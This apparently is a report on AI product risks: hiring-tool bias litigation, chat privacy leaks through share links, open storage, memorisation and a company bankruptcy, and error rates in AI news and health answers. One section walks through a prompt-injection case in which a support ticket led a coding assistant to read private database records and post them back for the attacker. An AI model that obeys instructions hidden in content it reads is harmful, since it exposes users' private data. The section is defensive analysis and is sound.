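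Lawyers with the power to demand documents have struggled too. *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* (Maatman, Brown and Underwood) describes a May 2026 ruling in which a magistrate judge refused to make Workday hand over its bias-testing data. Workday's lawyers had selected the data and used the results to give legal advice, so attorney-client privilege protected them. The judge also found that Workday did not control its customers' applicant data, although some of those customers had already told the plaintiffs to get the data from Workday.

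Maatman and colleagues advise companies to keep this protection by having lawyers direct their bias tests. There is a reasonable case for this, since a company that had to disclose every bad result might prefer not to test at all. But outsiders then cannot check claims such as Workday's that it rigorously tests its products for harm to protected groups.

New York City has tried to make such testing public. Local Law 144 requires employers that use automated hiring tools to obtain an independent bias audit every year and to notify candidates in advance. The city has enforced the law since July 2023. Fines can reach $1,500 for each repeat violation, and each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation.

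In a December 2025 audit, the state comptroller called the first two years of enforcement "ineffective". Mills reports that the city had misrouted complaints and reviewed employers' published bias audits only superficially. The responsible city department has agreed to carry out most of the comptroller's recommendations.

These findings show that an absence of complaints is poor evidence of fairness, though they do not show that any hiring tool in New York is biased. Applicants can complain only if they know that an employer used a tool, and an employer that illegally gives no notice removes the easiest way for them to find out.

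### The scenario

| Field | Entry | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| System | Recruiting software that grades or suggests applicants for many employers | Court order and company filings |
| Cause | Error: the tool treats age, race, sex or disability, or a detail that stands in for one of them, as a sign of poor fit | Alleged; Workday denies it |
| Failure | The tool gives a qualified person a low grade, and the recruiter rejects the application or never reads it | Alleged |
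| Safeguards that should have stopped it | The vendor's bias tests; the recruiter's own judgement; in New York City, a public bias audit | Test results confidential; use of grades varies by employer; state audit found weak enforcement |
| Person harmed | An applicant who may never learn that the employer used AI | Alleged |
| Severity | Loss of a fair chance at a job, possibly at many employers, and of the income | Alleged |
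| Likelihood | Unknown | No published error rate |

Most of this scenario's entries depend on the same lawsuit, and a planner should mark the whole scenario as alleged. It should be checked again after the March 2027 hearing, although that hearing will decide only whether the applicants can sue together.

Even so, a vendor should plan for this scenario before there is a verdict, because the exposure is so large. If AI features graded one in ten of the 356 million applications in 2024 and wrongly lowered one in 1,000 of those grades (both rates are invented for illustration), the errors would have affected about 35,600 applications that year.

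To find out the real rate, a vendor or employer needs each applicant's grade, outcome and group. Workday has confirmed that it can look up an applicant's Candidate Skills Match result if the customer consents, but the data given to the plaintiffs do not include age. Keeping age from the grading tool is a sensible precaution, but an employer that does not record age anywhere cannot check whether the precaution works. The employer could ask applicants for their age on a separate, optional form, keep the answers from recruiters and the tool, and use them only to compare pass rates.

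## Private data exposed by chat assistants

Job applicants may never learn what a screening tool recorded about them. Users of chat assistants, by contrast, type in the sensitive details themselves, and the provider usually stores them. Those details can then reach other people by four routes:

- A user shares a conversation with a few people, and a search engine or public feed shows it to everyone.
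- A company leaves its stored conversations open to outsiders.
- A model reproduces personal details from its training data, because it has memorised them.
- An outsider hides text in a document or message, and an assistant that reads it follows the text as an instruction. This is prompt injection.

Stored conversations can also legally pass to a new owner when a company fails. Users of the chatbot service Character.AI faced this possibility in late 2026.

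### Shared links in search results

A sharing feature copies a conversation to a web page that anyone with the address can usually open without logging in. If a search engine indexes the page, strangers can find the conversation by searching.

The largest such exposure in 2025 involved Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. When a user pressed "share", Grok created a link, but xAI also published the conversation on its website, where search engines could index it. Forbes (2025) reported that users saw no warning and that Google estimated it had listed more than 370,000 conversations. *Thousands of private user conversations with Elon Musk's Grok AI chatbot* (Nolan, 2025) reported that they included medical and psychological questions, business details and at least one password. Two users Forbes contacted had not known their chats were public.

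OpenAI briefly let ChatGPT users opt in to a feature that could make their chats appear in search results, and a notice told them so. Google still listed about 4,500 conversations, some of them highly personal, and Dataconomy's *ChatGPT conversations are showing up in Google search* (2025) says there may be more. OpenAI withdrew the feature and said it had created "too many opportunities for folks to accidentally share things". Meta's AI app posted shared chats to a public feed called Discover, and many users did not realise their chats were public.

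Grok's total was about 80 times ChatGPT's, although far more people used ChatGPT. ChatGPT's opt-in step and warning probably explain part of the difference, but how much is unclear without the number of people who shared a chat on each service. The warning was plainly not enough for everyone. This threat falls under "unawareness" in LINDDUN.

The problem returned in July 2026 with Claude, Anthropic's assistant. Reddit users found that a search limited to Claude's sharing address returned other people's conversations. TechSpot's *Hundreds of shared Claude chats, including resumes and health details* reported at least 200 of them. Axios' *Users' Claude creations are showing up in Google search* (2026) reported that apps and tools made with Claude were also appearing in search results. Search engines later dropped the links, but by then people had saved and circulated many of the conversations.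 The number of users affected remains unknown, according to *Think before you link* (2026), a note by the law firm Mishcon de Reya.

Southern (2026), in *Indexed Claude Chats Show Why Disallow Is Not Noindex*, explains why Google listed shared Claude chats despite two protections. The pages had a "noindex" instruction, which tells search engines not to list a page, and the site's robots.txt file told search engines not to open them. Because Google never opened the pages, it never saw the noindex instruction. It could still list their addresses if it found links to them elsewhere. Each protection was sensible by itself, but the robots.txt rule disabled the noindex instruction, so a team needs to test its safeguards together.

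Anthropic and Google each denied exposing the chats. *Ever shared a Claude chat?* (Horne, 2026) reports that Anthropic said outsiders could not guess or find a link unless a user had passed it on. Google replied that site owners decide which pages search engines may list. MediaPost's *Google Responds To Reports That AI Chats Leak Into Search* reports that Anthropic had given much the same explanation for an earlier exposure in 2025.

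Anthropic has a point, since a link that stays in a private email will not normally reach Google. But Claude's sharing option said "anyone with the link", which many people would take to mean anyone they gave it to. Anthropic was also in the best position to prevent the exposure, because it could have required a login or fixed the noindex fault for every shared chat at once, whereas each user would have had to know how search engines work.

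Strangers read private conversations, and loss of privacy is itself a harm. There is little evidence of anything worse. Reddit users said they had found Social Security numbers and details of cryptocurrency wallets, but neither Horne nor TechSpot reports a resulting theft. The OECD's monitor nevertheless classes the case as an incident because, according to OECD's *Claude AI Shared Chats Expose Sensitive Data via Google Search* (2026), use of the chatbot "directly led to harm". That label is defensible, although the fault was in an ordinary web page, not the model.

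### Conversations left in open storage

Chat services keep conversations in databases and cloud storage, as other online businesses keep customer records. Conversations are usually exposed because an access rule is missing or wrong. In *The biggest data leaker is probably not who you think it is*, Fadilpašić (2026) calls misconfigured databases the leading threat to data security in general, and AI companies face this threat too.

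In October 2026, the news site Cybernews reported that 302.ai, a service that offers many AI models in one place, had left a storage area open on the internet. It held 17.6 million files, including more than 144,000 chat logs with personal information, according to Tech Times UK's *AI Data Leak Exposes 22.7TB of Files* (2026). *Security breach at AI aggregator exposes over 18 million files* (Fadilpašić, 2026) gives a slightly higher total. Nobody has confirmed that a malicious outsider opened the files. On that evidence the case is closer to a hazard than an incident, though an owner who keeps poor access records may be unable to tell whether one did.

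tl;dv is an AI tool that records and summarises meetings. *tl;dv (Too Lazy; Didn't Validate)* (BobDaHacker, 2026) describes a flaw that let any logged-in user look up every other customer's meetings. The records covered 181,874 meetings and 84,312 users, and contained the organiser's email address, the time of the meeting and an identifier that could be used to join the call. About 1,000 of the meetings were in progress at any given moment. To demonstrate the flaw, the researcher joined a live call with more than 157 participants at Malaysia's education ministry.

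BobDaHacker reported the flaw on 28 January 2026 and found it still unfixed in July. This is one person's account of the exchange with the company. Developers can easily test for this kind of flaw by creating two accounts and trying to read one account's records from the other. Someone at the company also has to read security reports and act on them.

Mireshghallah and Li (2025), in *Position*, a paper on privacy in language models, list several earlier cases:

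| Service | Date | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | January 2025 | Researchers found an open database with over a million log lines, including chat history and secret keys |
| OmniGPT | February 2025 | A breach compromised more than 34 million messages and 30,000 accounts |
| Meta AI | July 2025 | A reported flaw let users see other people's private prompts and the answers |

The OmniGPT breach exposed the most messages of any of these cases. Mireshghallah and Li do not trace what happened to individual users afterwards, so we know that many people lost privacy but not how many also lost money or were harmed in other ways.

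A planner who relied on the AI Incident Database could miss this route almost entirely, because the database excludes leaks that no AI component caused, which probably rules out cases like 302.ai's. That rule makes sense for a database about AI failures, but a threat model for an AI product has to cover these leaks too, because users lose their privacy whichever component fails.

*Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* (2025) analysed 202 privacy and ethical incidents from 2023 and 2024, all from the AIAAIC Repository. Organisational decisions and failures to follow the law caused many of the incidents, and AI developers disclosed few of them.

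### Why models retain personal details

During training, a model learns to predict the next piece of text. It can predict most text from general patterns of language, but a phone number follows no pattern, so the model must retain it to predict it reliably. *R.R* (2025), a paper on extracting personal data, uses the term "unintended memorization" for retaining rare details that have little to do with what the model is supposed to learn. A model is more likely to retain details that are repeated in its training data, because it gets more practice at predicting them.

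Larger models also memorise more, and longer prompts extract more of what they memorised. A model might not complete someone's address from a name alone, but might do so when given the whole paragraph that preceded the address in the training data.

In the basic test for memorisation, researchers give a model the opening words of a passage they know was in its training data and check whether it continues the passage word for word. The extraction rate is the share of passages that the model completes. *Identifying and Mitigating Privacy Risks Stemming from Language Models* (2023) reviews early results. Researchers found about 600 memorised passages in GPT-2, an early OpenAI model trained on 40 GB of data. GPT-J, a larger model with six billion parameters, had memorised at least 1% of its training data. Both models are now very old by the field's standards, and these results are weak evidence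 of how often a current assistant would reveal someone's address.

For personal data, *Use of LLMs for Illicit Purposes* (2023) sets out three measures that differ in how much the attacker already knows:

| Measure | What the attacker has | What the attacker tries to do |
|---|---|---|
| Extraction | Only the model | Get it to produce personal details from its training data |
| Reconstruction | Training text with the details removed | Get the model to fill in the gap |
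| Inference | The same text and a list of possible answers | Get the model to pick the right one |

A high score on the inference test can be misleading. If the list contains two towns, a model with no information about the person will be right half the time. Even in a reconstruction test, a model may answer "London" for someone in England because so many people live there. Researchers therefore need to separate memory from guesswork. *Hubble* (2025) trained open models on text with added biographies and chats, so the researchers knew exactly which personal details were in each model's training data.

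Commercial assistants are harder to test because their developers rarely publish the training data, so an outsider often cannot tell a memorised address from an invented one. Safety training does not always prevent leaks, since *R.R* also cites attacks that bypass it and recover sensitive training data.

Mireshghallah and Li consider the danger from pre-training "overrated". Pre-training is the long first stage in which a model learns from a vast collection of text. Developers typically show the model each passage only a few times, among many varied others, and people can usually extract only text that the model has seen many times. Much of the text was also already public.

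This argument is fair for averages, but it is less reassuring for the few people whose data a model has memorised. *Beyond Data Privacy* (2025), a survey of privacy risks, cites research that found average extraction rates are not a sufficient measure. Suppose a model has memorised the details of 0.01% of a pharmacy chain's 100,000 customers. That is still ten people whose details it could repeat to anyone who finds the right prompt.

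Mireshghallah and Li are more concerned about fine-tuning, in which a developer trains an existing model further on a smaller collection of data, often several times over. This data may include customers' messages. The two cite research by Ramakrishnan and Balaji in which fine-tuning raised memorisation rates from 0–5% to 60–75%. A company that fine-tunes a model on old support conversations therefore takes on a much larger risk than one that uses the model unchanged.

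Users have limited control over whether their chats become training data. By September 2025, all the major providers whose policies Mireshghallah and Li examined collected consumer chats unless users opted out. Anthropic had just adopted this policy and extended storage from 30 days to five years for users who did not opt out. At OpenAI, giving an answer a thumbs up or down could put the whole conversation into training even if the user had opted out.

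The developer can do more, by removing duplicates and personal details before training or by not training on customers' messages. Most evidence for this route comes from weaknesses that researchers demonstrated in tests. None of these studies documents a particular person harmed because a commercial assistant recited their details.

### Hidden instructions in mail, files and tickets

A company can let an assistant look up private records when it needs them instead of training the model on them. This avoids memorisation but exposes the model to prompt injection. The model receives its owner's instructions, the user's question and any document it opens as one stream of text, and it has no fully reliable way to distinguish instructions it should follow from material it should only read.

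Mireshghallah and Li describe a case from 2025 that involved Supabase, a database service. In outline, it had four stages:

1. An outsider wrote a support ticket that contained instructions for an AI assistant.
2. A coding assistant with access to the whole database read the ticket.
3. The assistant followed the instructions and looked up private data.
4. It wrote the data back into the ticket, where the outsider could read it.

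The assistant already had permission to do everything it did, so nobody had to steal a password. The developer who connected the assistant could have prevented the leak by giving it access only to the records needed for that ticket.

Mireshghallah and Li call this an incident, but they don't name any customer whose data an attacker took or give a number of records. A planner should therefore treat it as a demonstrated weakness rather than a recorded harm. It still shows the whole path from a stranger's message to an exposed database, which a test of the model alone would not.

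The writer Simon Willison identified three abilities that are dangerous in combination: access to private data, exposure to text from untrusted sources, and a way to send information out. An assistant that reads a customer's prescriptions and answers only that customer has just the first. If it also reads incoming email and can send replies, it has all three. The most dependable protection is to remove one of them. A filter that looks for suspicious instructions is weaker, because an attacker can keep rewording the message until it gets through.

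Companies often rely on users to approve an assistant's actions. Mireshghallah and Li cite several studies in which people were poor at spotting privacy problems in those actions. This is unsurprising if the assistant asks for approval many times a day and nearly every request is harmless.

An assistant can also leak data without an attacker. For example, when drafting an email to a colleague, it may include details of a medical appointment from the user's calendar. In a 2023 test called ConfAIde, GPT-4 revealed private information in inappropriate situations 39% of the time and ChatGPT 57% of the time. Those models are long out of date, so the figures don't show how often current assistants do this, but the failure still belongs in a threat model.

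### Who gets the conversations when a company fails

Character.AI let people, many of them teenagers, create chatbot characters and talk to them as friends, therapists or romantic partners. Its owner, Character Technologies, filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026 and began to sell its assets, including users' accounts and chat histories, under the court's supervision.

Thirty-nine states, Washington, D.C., and the US Trustee, the Justice Department official who oversees bankruptcy cases, asked for a privacy ombudsman to advise the court on which data the company could sell and on what terms. The company argued that its privacy policy already permitted the transfer, according to *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026). In late October the judge only encouraged the company to consider an ombudsman. The court later ordered one, according to a statement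 by North Carolina's attorney general cited in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Logs Sale* (2026).

Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*, found that the draft contract for buyers contained none of the nine conditions the states had requested. Character.AI chose Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC as the opening bidder when that firm was one day old. It tried to keep the people behind the bidder secret until the judge made disclosure a condition of the auction. The investment firm Octave Advisors backed the bidder, according to Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*.

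Forty-two attorneys general opposed the sale of data that they said included the chat histories of more than 21 million American accounts, 2.1 million belonging to minors. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *A Huge Cache of Underage Goon Fodder Is Being Auctioned Off* that the records also contain IP addresses, location information and risk scores.

Smirks and Pangs won Character.ai's bankruptcy auction. Character.ai's statement, *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), values the bid at more than $32 million in cash and other consideration. The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) puts the cash portion at $24.7 million. As of 5 December, the court had not approved the sale, and a hearing was due on 7 and 8 December.

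The company says it is not selling to a data buyer, because the new owner will run the service and users will keep their characters and chat histories. It also says it will not transfer the accounts of users under 18 or any associated data. Some users would be upset to lose years of conversations, and a buyer who continues the service has a reason to keep their trust.

However, the company can exclude minors only if it knows who they are. A 15-year-old who gave a false age could still be in the adult group unless the company has detected the false age. The buyer will also get the AI models, and deleting an account does not delete what a model may have learned from that account's conversations. In *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data* (2026), Jones argues that the court should pause the sale until it establishes how the company built those models and whether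 the company had the right to use the data.

Jones also recalls a test by two consumer groups in which a Character.AI chatbot posing as a therapist promised, "Anything you share here stays just between you and me." A chatbot can't guarantee this, because its promise doesn't bind a future owner or a court. From May 2025, for example, a court order in a lawsuit by the New York Times required OpenAI to preserve consumer chats, even those users had deleted.

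The sale is a hazard so far, since no data has passed to the buyer and nobody has shown that the transfer would harm a particular user. Any harm would result from a design choice, because Character.AI could have set short storage periods while it was solvent, or promised in its policy to ask users before transferring their chats. A bankrupt company has less freedom to make such promises, because its creditors want the highest price.

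### Recorded exposure and research effort

Mireshghallah and Li examined what privacy researchers had focused on. They collected papers from eight leading conferences on AI, language technology and security between 2016 and 2025, and used a language model to sort the 1,322 papers on AI privacy by the kind of leak they addressed. Their category for direct chat leakage includes leaks through both sharing features and security failures.

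| Route | Exposure on record | Harm to a person | Share of papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing features | More than 370,000 Grok conversations | Loss of privacy; later losses not shown | 43.6%, together with security failures |
| Security failures | More than 34 million OmniGPT messages | Loss of privacy; later losses not shown | Included above |
| Memorisation | About 600 passages from GPT-2, in tests | Not shown | 48.4% |
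| Prompt injection and other leaks through an assistant's actions | One database, with no number of records | Not shown | 2.0% |

The remaining 6% of papers concern assistants that work out personal traits from innocent-looking text or photographs, or gather scattered public facts about someone.

The first two rows use different units, messages and conversations, but this is unlikely to change their order. If an average conversation had 20 messages, the OmniGPT breach would have exposed 1.7 million conversations, over four times the Grok total. Security failures therefore account for the most recorded exposure, followed by sharing features, though researchers have studied memorisation the most.

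The percentages understate the mismatch, because much of the work on direct chat leakage concerns ways to avoid collecting data centrally or to compute on encrypted text. These methods could protect chats from a breach, but they are often expensive and would not correct a misleading share button. However, the study covers a decade, and chat assistants became popular only near its end. It also leaves out conferences on how people use technology, where research on confusing privacy settings is more likely to appear.

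Recorded cases also give an incomplete picture of exposure. Anyone could count the Grok conversations with a search engine, and a researcher can find an open database by scanning the internet. But a prompt injection may leave no trace except assistant activity that looks normal, and people whose details a model repeats to a stranger will probably never find out. The small number of recorded cases for these last two routes is weak evidence that they are safe.

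A planner should therefore address ordinary access controls and sharing settings first, because their failures are common and the fixes are cheap and well understood. Prompt injection is equally urgent wherever an assistant has all three of Willison's abilities, even if no victim has been recorded, since one hidden instruction could expose everything the assistant can read. Memorisation can usually wait unless the company trains or fine-tunes a model on private data, in which case it should test for leaks before release.

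Storing less data limits the damage from several of these failures, because an intruder, a court or a buyer cannot obtain a conversation that the company has deleted. But a company that deletes everything immediately cannot investigate a complaint that its assistant gave someone a dangerous answer. One compromise is to delete most chats after a short, fixed period and keep only those connected to a complaint or a safety review, which only a few staff can open.

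## Wrong answers about news and health

Chat assistants can also harm people by giving them wrong answers. Hallucinations, which are false statements presented as fact, are common. Other wrong answers come from real articles that are out of date. Researchers have measured both kinds of error in chatbots and in the AI summaries that search engines show above their links, but most of these tests assess only the answers and don't measure any harm that follows.

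### The broadcasters' study

The BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, ran one of the largest tests of AI answers about news. For the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put questions in 14 languages to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in May and June 2025.

All the broadcasters used the same 30 questions, such as "Who is the Pope?", which came from real audience searches. Some added local questions. Each prompt began by asking the assistant to use that broadcaster's sources where possible. 271 journalists graded more than 3,000 answers without knowing which assistant had written them. The main results come from the 2,709 answers to the shared questions.

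The journalists graded each answer on five criteria:

- accuracy, including the accuracy of quotations
- sourcing, meaning whether the cited sources support the claims
- a clear separation of opinion from fact
- editorialising, meaning the addition of a view that the cited source does not express
- enough context for a reader who is not an expert

For each criterion they could choose "no issues", "some issues", "significant issues" or "don't know". An inaccuracy was significant if it could materially mislead the reader. Staff at each broadcaster then checked every significant issue.

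Of all the answers, 45% had at least one significant issue. Sourcing was the most common problem (31%), followed by accuracy (20%) and context (14%). Gemini did far worse than the others overall, but not on facts:

| Answers with a significant issue | ChatGPT | Copilot | Gemini | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any kind | 36% | 37% | 76% | 30% |
| Sourcing | 24% | 15% | 72% | 15% |
| Accuracy, leaving quotations aside | 20% | 18% | 14% | 16% |

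Gemini's main fault was missing or misleading sources, so the 76% does not mean that it was wrong three times out of four. Each of the four assistants had significant accuracy issues, including problems with quotations, in 18 to 22% of its answers.

Some errors were outdated facts. In late May 2025, ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini each named Francis as the current pope in at least one answer, although he had died in April. Copilot's answer included the date of his death. Copilot also described a bird flu vaccine trial as "underway in Oxford" based on a BBC article from 2006. Other errors were hallucinations in the strict sense. Asked about a strike by refuse collectors in Birmingham, Perplexity attributed quotations to a union and the city council, but nobody could find those quotations.

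The error rate also depended on the question. Significant issues other than sourcing appeared in 48% of answers about whether Donald Trump was starting a trade war, compared with 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup.

### How far to trust the 45%

The full title of EBU's press release *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025) gives the rate as "45% of the time". That overstates the result, because the 45% includes answers that have correct facts but no usable link. The 20% figure for accuracy problems is closer to what most readers would understand by "misrepresent".

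The graders also had a stake in the outcome. AI assistants compete with broadcasters for audiences, and the EBU was asking regulators to act against AI companies. Hiding the assistants' names prevented graders from favouring one over another, but they could still have been too strict with all four. The journalists did not apply the same grading to human-written summaries, so the study has no human error rate for comparison.

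On the other hand, the broadcasters chose ordinary questions and did not try to trip the assistants up. They also had to settle the list well in advance, which left out most breaking news, where assistants are known to struggle. The study may therefore understate errors about same-day events.

In the BBC's own evaluations, the share of answers with a significant issue fell from 51% of 362 in an earlier round, with answers from December 2024, to 37% of 237 in the later one. The share with accuracy issues fell from 31% to 25%, which could be due to chance in samples of this size. The BBC used paid versions of three of the assistants in the first round and free versions in the second, so the comparison may understate the improvement.

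The models that gave all these answers, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, are now well out of date. The EBU was still citing the 2025 figures in July 2026, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026). By then, 10% of people in a large international survey used chatbots for news, up from 7% a year earlier.

### Newer tests of chatbots

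NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tests whether chatbots repeat false claims that are spreading online. In January 2026 it tested 11 chatbots on 10 such claims, and they repeated the claims more than 28% of the time (*Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor*, 2026).

The trend in this test depends on how one treats refusals. NewsGuard (2025) reported that the rate of false answers had nearly doubled in a year, from 18% to 35%. But the share of questions on which the chatbots resisted the false claim also rose, from 51% to 65%. Both could rise because the chatbots had declined to answer 31% of the questions in August 2024 and none in August 2025. A refusal annoys someone who is merely curious, but it is much safer than a false answer for someone about to act on it.

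One explanation, from OpenAI research that EBU cites, is that developers train and test models in ways that reward guessing over admitting ignorance, much as a multiple-choice exam does when it has no penalty for wrong answers.

Some measures of hallucination count how often a model guesses when it doesn't know the answer. Suppose one assistant answers 90 of 100 questions correctly and 10 incorrectly. A second answers 60 correctly and 10 incorrectly, and declines to answer the other 30. Both give 10 wrong answers, but the first guesses every time it doesn't know, while the second guesses only a quarter of the time. A planner needs the number of wrong answers to estimate harm, and the guessing rate to judge whether the assistant could have avoided them.

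In July 2026 the US broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard tested six chatbots on 15 false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran. They asked two questions about each story, one neutral and one that assumed the story was true. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports that the chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time. *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that 12 of the 180 answers failed to challenge the story at all, compared with 18 of 120 pages of ordinary search results.

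The chatbots did better than search even though a page of search results passed if it had a single relevant link that did not repeat the falsehood. But some chatbot answers were mixed. Meta AI attributed a false story about Ukrainian soldiers to a French magazine that had never published it. Its warning that it had found no official confirmation came only in the sixth paragraph, where a hurried reader would miss it.

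AI summaries at the top of search pages did worse than chatbots or ordinary links. Google's summaries debunked most of the stories, while Microsoft Bing's appeared for fewer than half of the questions and usually failed. Google objected that the questions were "rare" and that many of the failed answers still contained useful context and links.

### Google's health summaries

In January 2026 the Guardian published an investigation of the medical advice in Google's summaries, called AI Overviews. The OECD monitor's entry on the case, *Google AI Overviews Spread Harmful Health Misinformation* (2026), mentions dangerous recommendations for people with cancer and liver disease. Its summary cites experts who say such errors could worsen patients' health or increase deaths. Because this describes possible harm, the case is a hazard under the OECD's definitions until someone identifies a patient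 who was hurt.

Google disputed the findings. According to Search Engine Journal, the company replied that many of the examples were "incomplete screenshots", that the summaries linked to reputable sources and recommended expert advice, and that the "vast majority" were factual and helpful. Google also said the summaries were about as accurate as its older search features.

The Guardian later examined the disclaimers on this advice. The Irish Examiner's *Google puts users at risk by downplaying health disclaimers under AI Overviews* reports that Google did not deny that the disclaimers were missing when users first saw medical advice, or that they appeared below the summary in smaller, lighter type.

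Neither a handful of bad examples nor the phrase "vast majority" gives an error rate. Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence in *Does the Citation Matter?*. In September 2026, they asked Google 3,611 health questions from a test set for which physicians had listed what a good answer should include and which errors it should avoid. Overviews appeared for 96.4% of the questions. An AI model, GPT-4.1, graded the Overviews against the physicians' lists. In a check on 3,000 examples, its grades agreed with physicians' grades slightly better than physicians agreed with one another.

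The results partly support both Google's claim and the Guardian's concern. The model graded overviews on a general check for factual errors, and 93.4% passed. But for 2,065 of the questions, physicians had listed specific inaccurate or potentially harmful claims, and 22.2% of the overviews for those questions made at least one of them. One listed error was advice to check blood levels every two weeks for a drug that can become toxic within days. Of the overviews that passed the general check, 28% contained one of the listed errors, so a general check is a poor way to look for dangerous advice.

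Omissions were more common than false statements. The overviews earned only 21.6% of the available points for completeness. They did much better on emergencies, advising urgent care appropriately in 94.9% of 413 cases, but they still got about 21 wrong.

Links to reputable sources, which Google offered in its defence, were a poor guide to accuracy. Agnoli and colleagues estimate that the cited pages supported only 57% of the statements that carried a citation. Overviews with well-supported statements were no more accurate than others, and those with no sources were about as accurate. Sources were also missing more often from overviews on high-risk questions (17.6%) than from those on low-risk ones (6.4%).

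The test questions averaged 44 words, much longer than a typical search query, and the physicians had written their lists for answers slightly longer than Google's. Restricting the analysis to short, single questions did not change the main conclusions.

### Why the rates disagree

Two other tests of AI Overviews found problems much less often. The AI startup Oumi, working for the New York Times, ran 4,326 searches based on short factual questions. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* reports that the share of correct answers rose from 85% in October 2025 to 91% in February 2026, after Google upgraded the model. In *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) collected 7,583 overviews on trending searches in spring 2026. They split the text into 98,020 claims and found that the cited pages did not support 11% of them.

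These results are hard to compare because each team counted something different:

| Test | Questions | What counted as a failure | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| EBU and BBC, 2025 | Common news questions | A significant issue of any kind | 45% of answers |
| NewsGuard, January 2026 | False claims in the news | Repeating the claim | Over 28% of answers |
| Oumi, February 2026 | Short factual questions | A wrong answer | 9% of answers |
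| Xu and colleagues, spring 2026 | Trending searches | A claim the cited pages do not support | 11% of claims |
| NPR, July 2026 | State propaganda | Not challenging the story at all | 7% of chatbot answers |
| Agnoli and colleagues, September 2026 | Health questions with a foreseeable error | Making a claim that physicians had warned against | 22% of answers |

The error rate depends heavily on whether it is measured per claim or per overview. The overviews that Xu and colleagues checked contained about 13 claims on average. If each claim had an independent 11% chance of lacking support, 78% of the overviews would contain at least one unsupported claim. Unsupported claims probably cluster in the same overviews, so the true share is probably lower, but it is likely to be well above 11%.

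An unsupported claim can still be true, since the cited page may just not mention it. Of the 11% of claims that were unsupported, about four points conflicted with a source and seven weren't addressed by any source. Even a single test can produce opposite headlines. The 50% in the title of Oumi's own account, *Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy* (Webb, 2026), must include more than wrong answers, because only 9% of answers were wrong.

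A trend is credible only if the same team repeats the same test, as Oumi did. Putting these figures in date order therefore doesn't show that AI improved from 45% to 7% and then got worse again. A planner should pick the test whose questions are most like those the product's users ask or, better, grade a sample of the product's own answers.

### From a wrong answer to a harm

A wrong health answer hurts someone only after several further steps. The person has to see it, believe it, act on it, and suffer as a result. Here is the calculation for 10 million people who each read one health summary:

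| Step | Rate | People remaining | Basis for the rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read a health summary | – | 10,000,000 | Invented |
| The summary contains a harmful or inaccurate claim | 13% | 1,300,000 | Measured on test questions |
| The reader believes the claim | 50% | 650,000 | Assumed |
| The reader acts on it | 2% | 13,000 | Assumed |
| The action hurts someone | 1% | 130 | Assumed |

The 13% comes from dividing the number of errors Agnoli and colleagues found by the number of overviews they graded, including those for which physicians had not named an error. The rate is probably lower for everyday searches, which are simpler.

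Since the rates are multiplied together, a tenfold error in any one of them changes the result tenfold. If the last two rates are both ten times too high, the summaries hurt one or two people instead of 130, and if both are ten times too low, they hurt 13,000. Researchers have put most of their effort into the 13% rate, which adds the least uncertainty, since replacing it with 9% or 22% only changes the result to 90 or 220.

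There is some indirect evidence about whether people believe AI answers. BBC research found that just over a third of UK adults, and nearly half of those under 35, completely trust AI to summarise information accurately. Only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links (Reeves, 2026, *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms*). Xu and colleagues cite a randomised experiment in which AI Overviews reduced clicks on ordinary search results by 38%. These findings don't measure how many people believe a particular wrong answer, and none of the tests above followed readers to see what they did.

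The steps also depend on one another. Few people believe an absurd answer, and someone who is already ill is more likely both to act on bad advice and to be hurt by it. Each rate therefore has to describe the people who reached that step, so a survey of the general public may give the wrong figure. A provider could get a better estimate by contacting a sample of users who saw an answer it later found to be wrong and asking what they did.

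Exposure is easy to overestimate as well. Search Engine Land calculates that Google may give tens of millions of wrong answers an hour, based on 5 trillion searches a year and Oumi's error rate. This assumes that every search produces an AI Overview. In Xu and colleagues' sample, only 13.7% did, which would reduce the figure to about 7 million an hour. That is still a large number, but most of those answers would be about things nobody acts on.

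The calculation also leaves out what people would have done without the summary. Some would have found a worse page, and others would have learned that they needed a doctor. A company deciding whether to offer summaries needs to compare outcomes with and without them, whereas someone recording harm can just count the injuries.

A false news answer can damage the reputation of a person or organisation as soon as readers believe it. ChatGPT, for example, stated that Merseyside Police had reopened a murder investigation after a wrongly convicted man's exoneration. According to the BBC article it cited, the new investigation had started while his appeal was under way. Publishers can also lose readers' trust, since 42% of UK adults say they would trust a news source less if an AI summary of its work contained errors.

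### The scenario

The health case gives a scenario in which the evidence is strong for the error and weak for everything after it:

| Field | Entry | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| System | AI summary above search results | Audits of the live product |
| Cause | Error: the model states a false medical claim or leaves out a vital warning | Measured on test questions |
| Failure | The reader takes the summary as sufficient advice and does not check it | Surveys and click data, indirect |
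| Safeguards that should have stopped it | Links to sources; a disclaimer; withholding the summary for risky questions | Links often fail to support the text; disclaimer easy to miss; summaries appeared for nearly all test questions |
| Person harmed | The reader, or someone in the reader's care, such as a child | Plausible from the questions people ask |
| Severity | Delayed treatment, poisoning or death at worst | Experts' warnings |
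| Likelihood | Unknown | Error rate measured; rates of belief, action and injury not measured |

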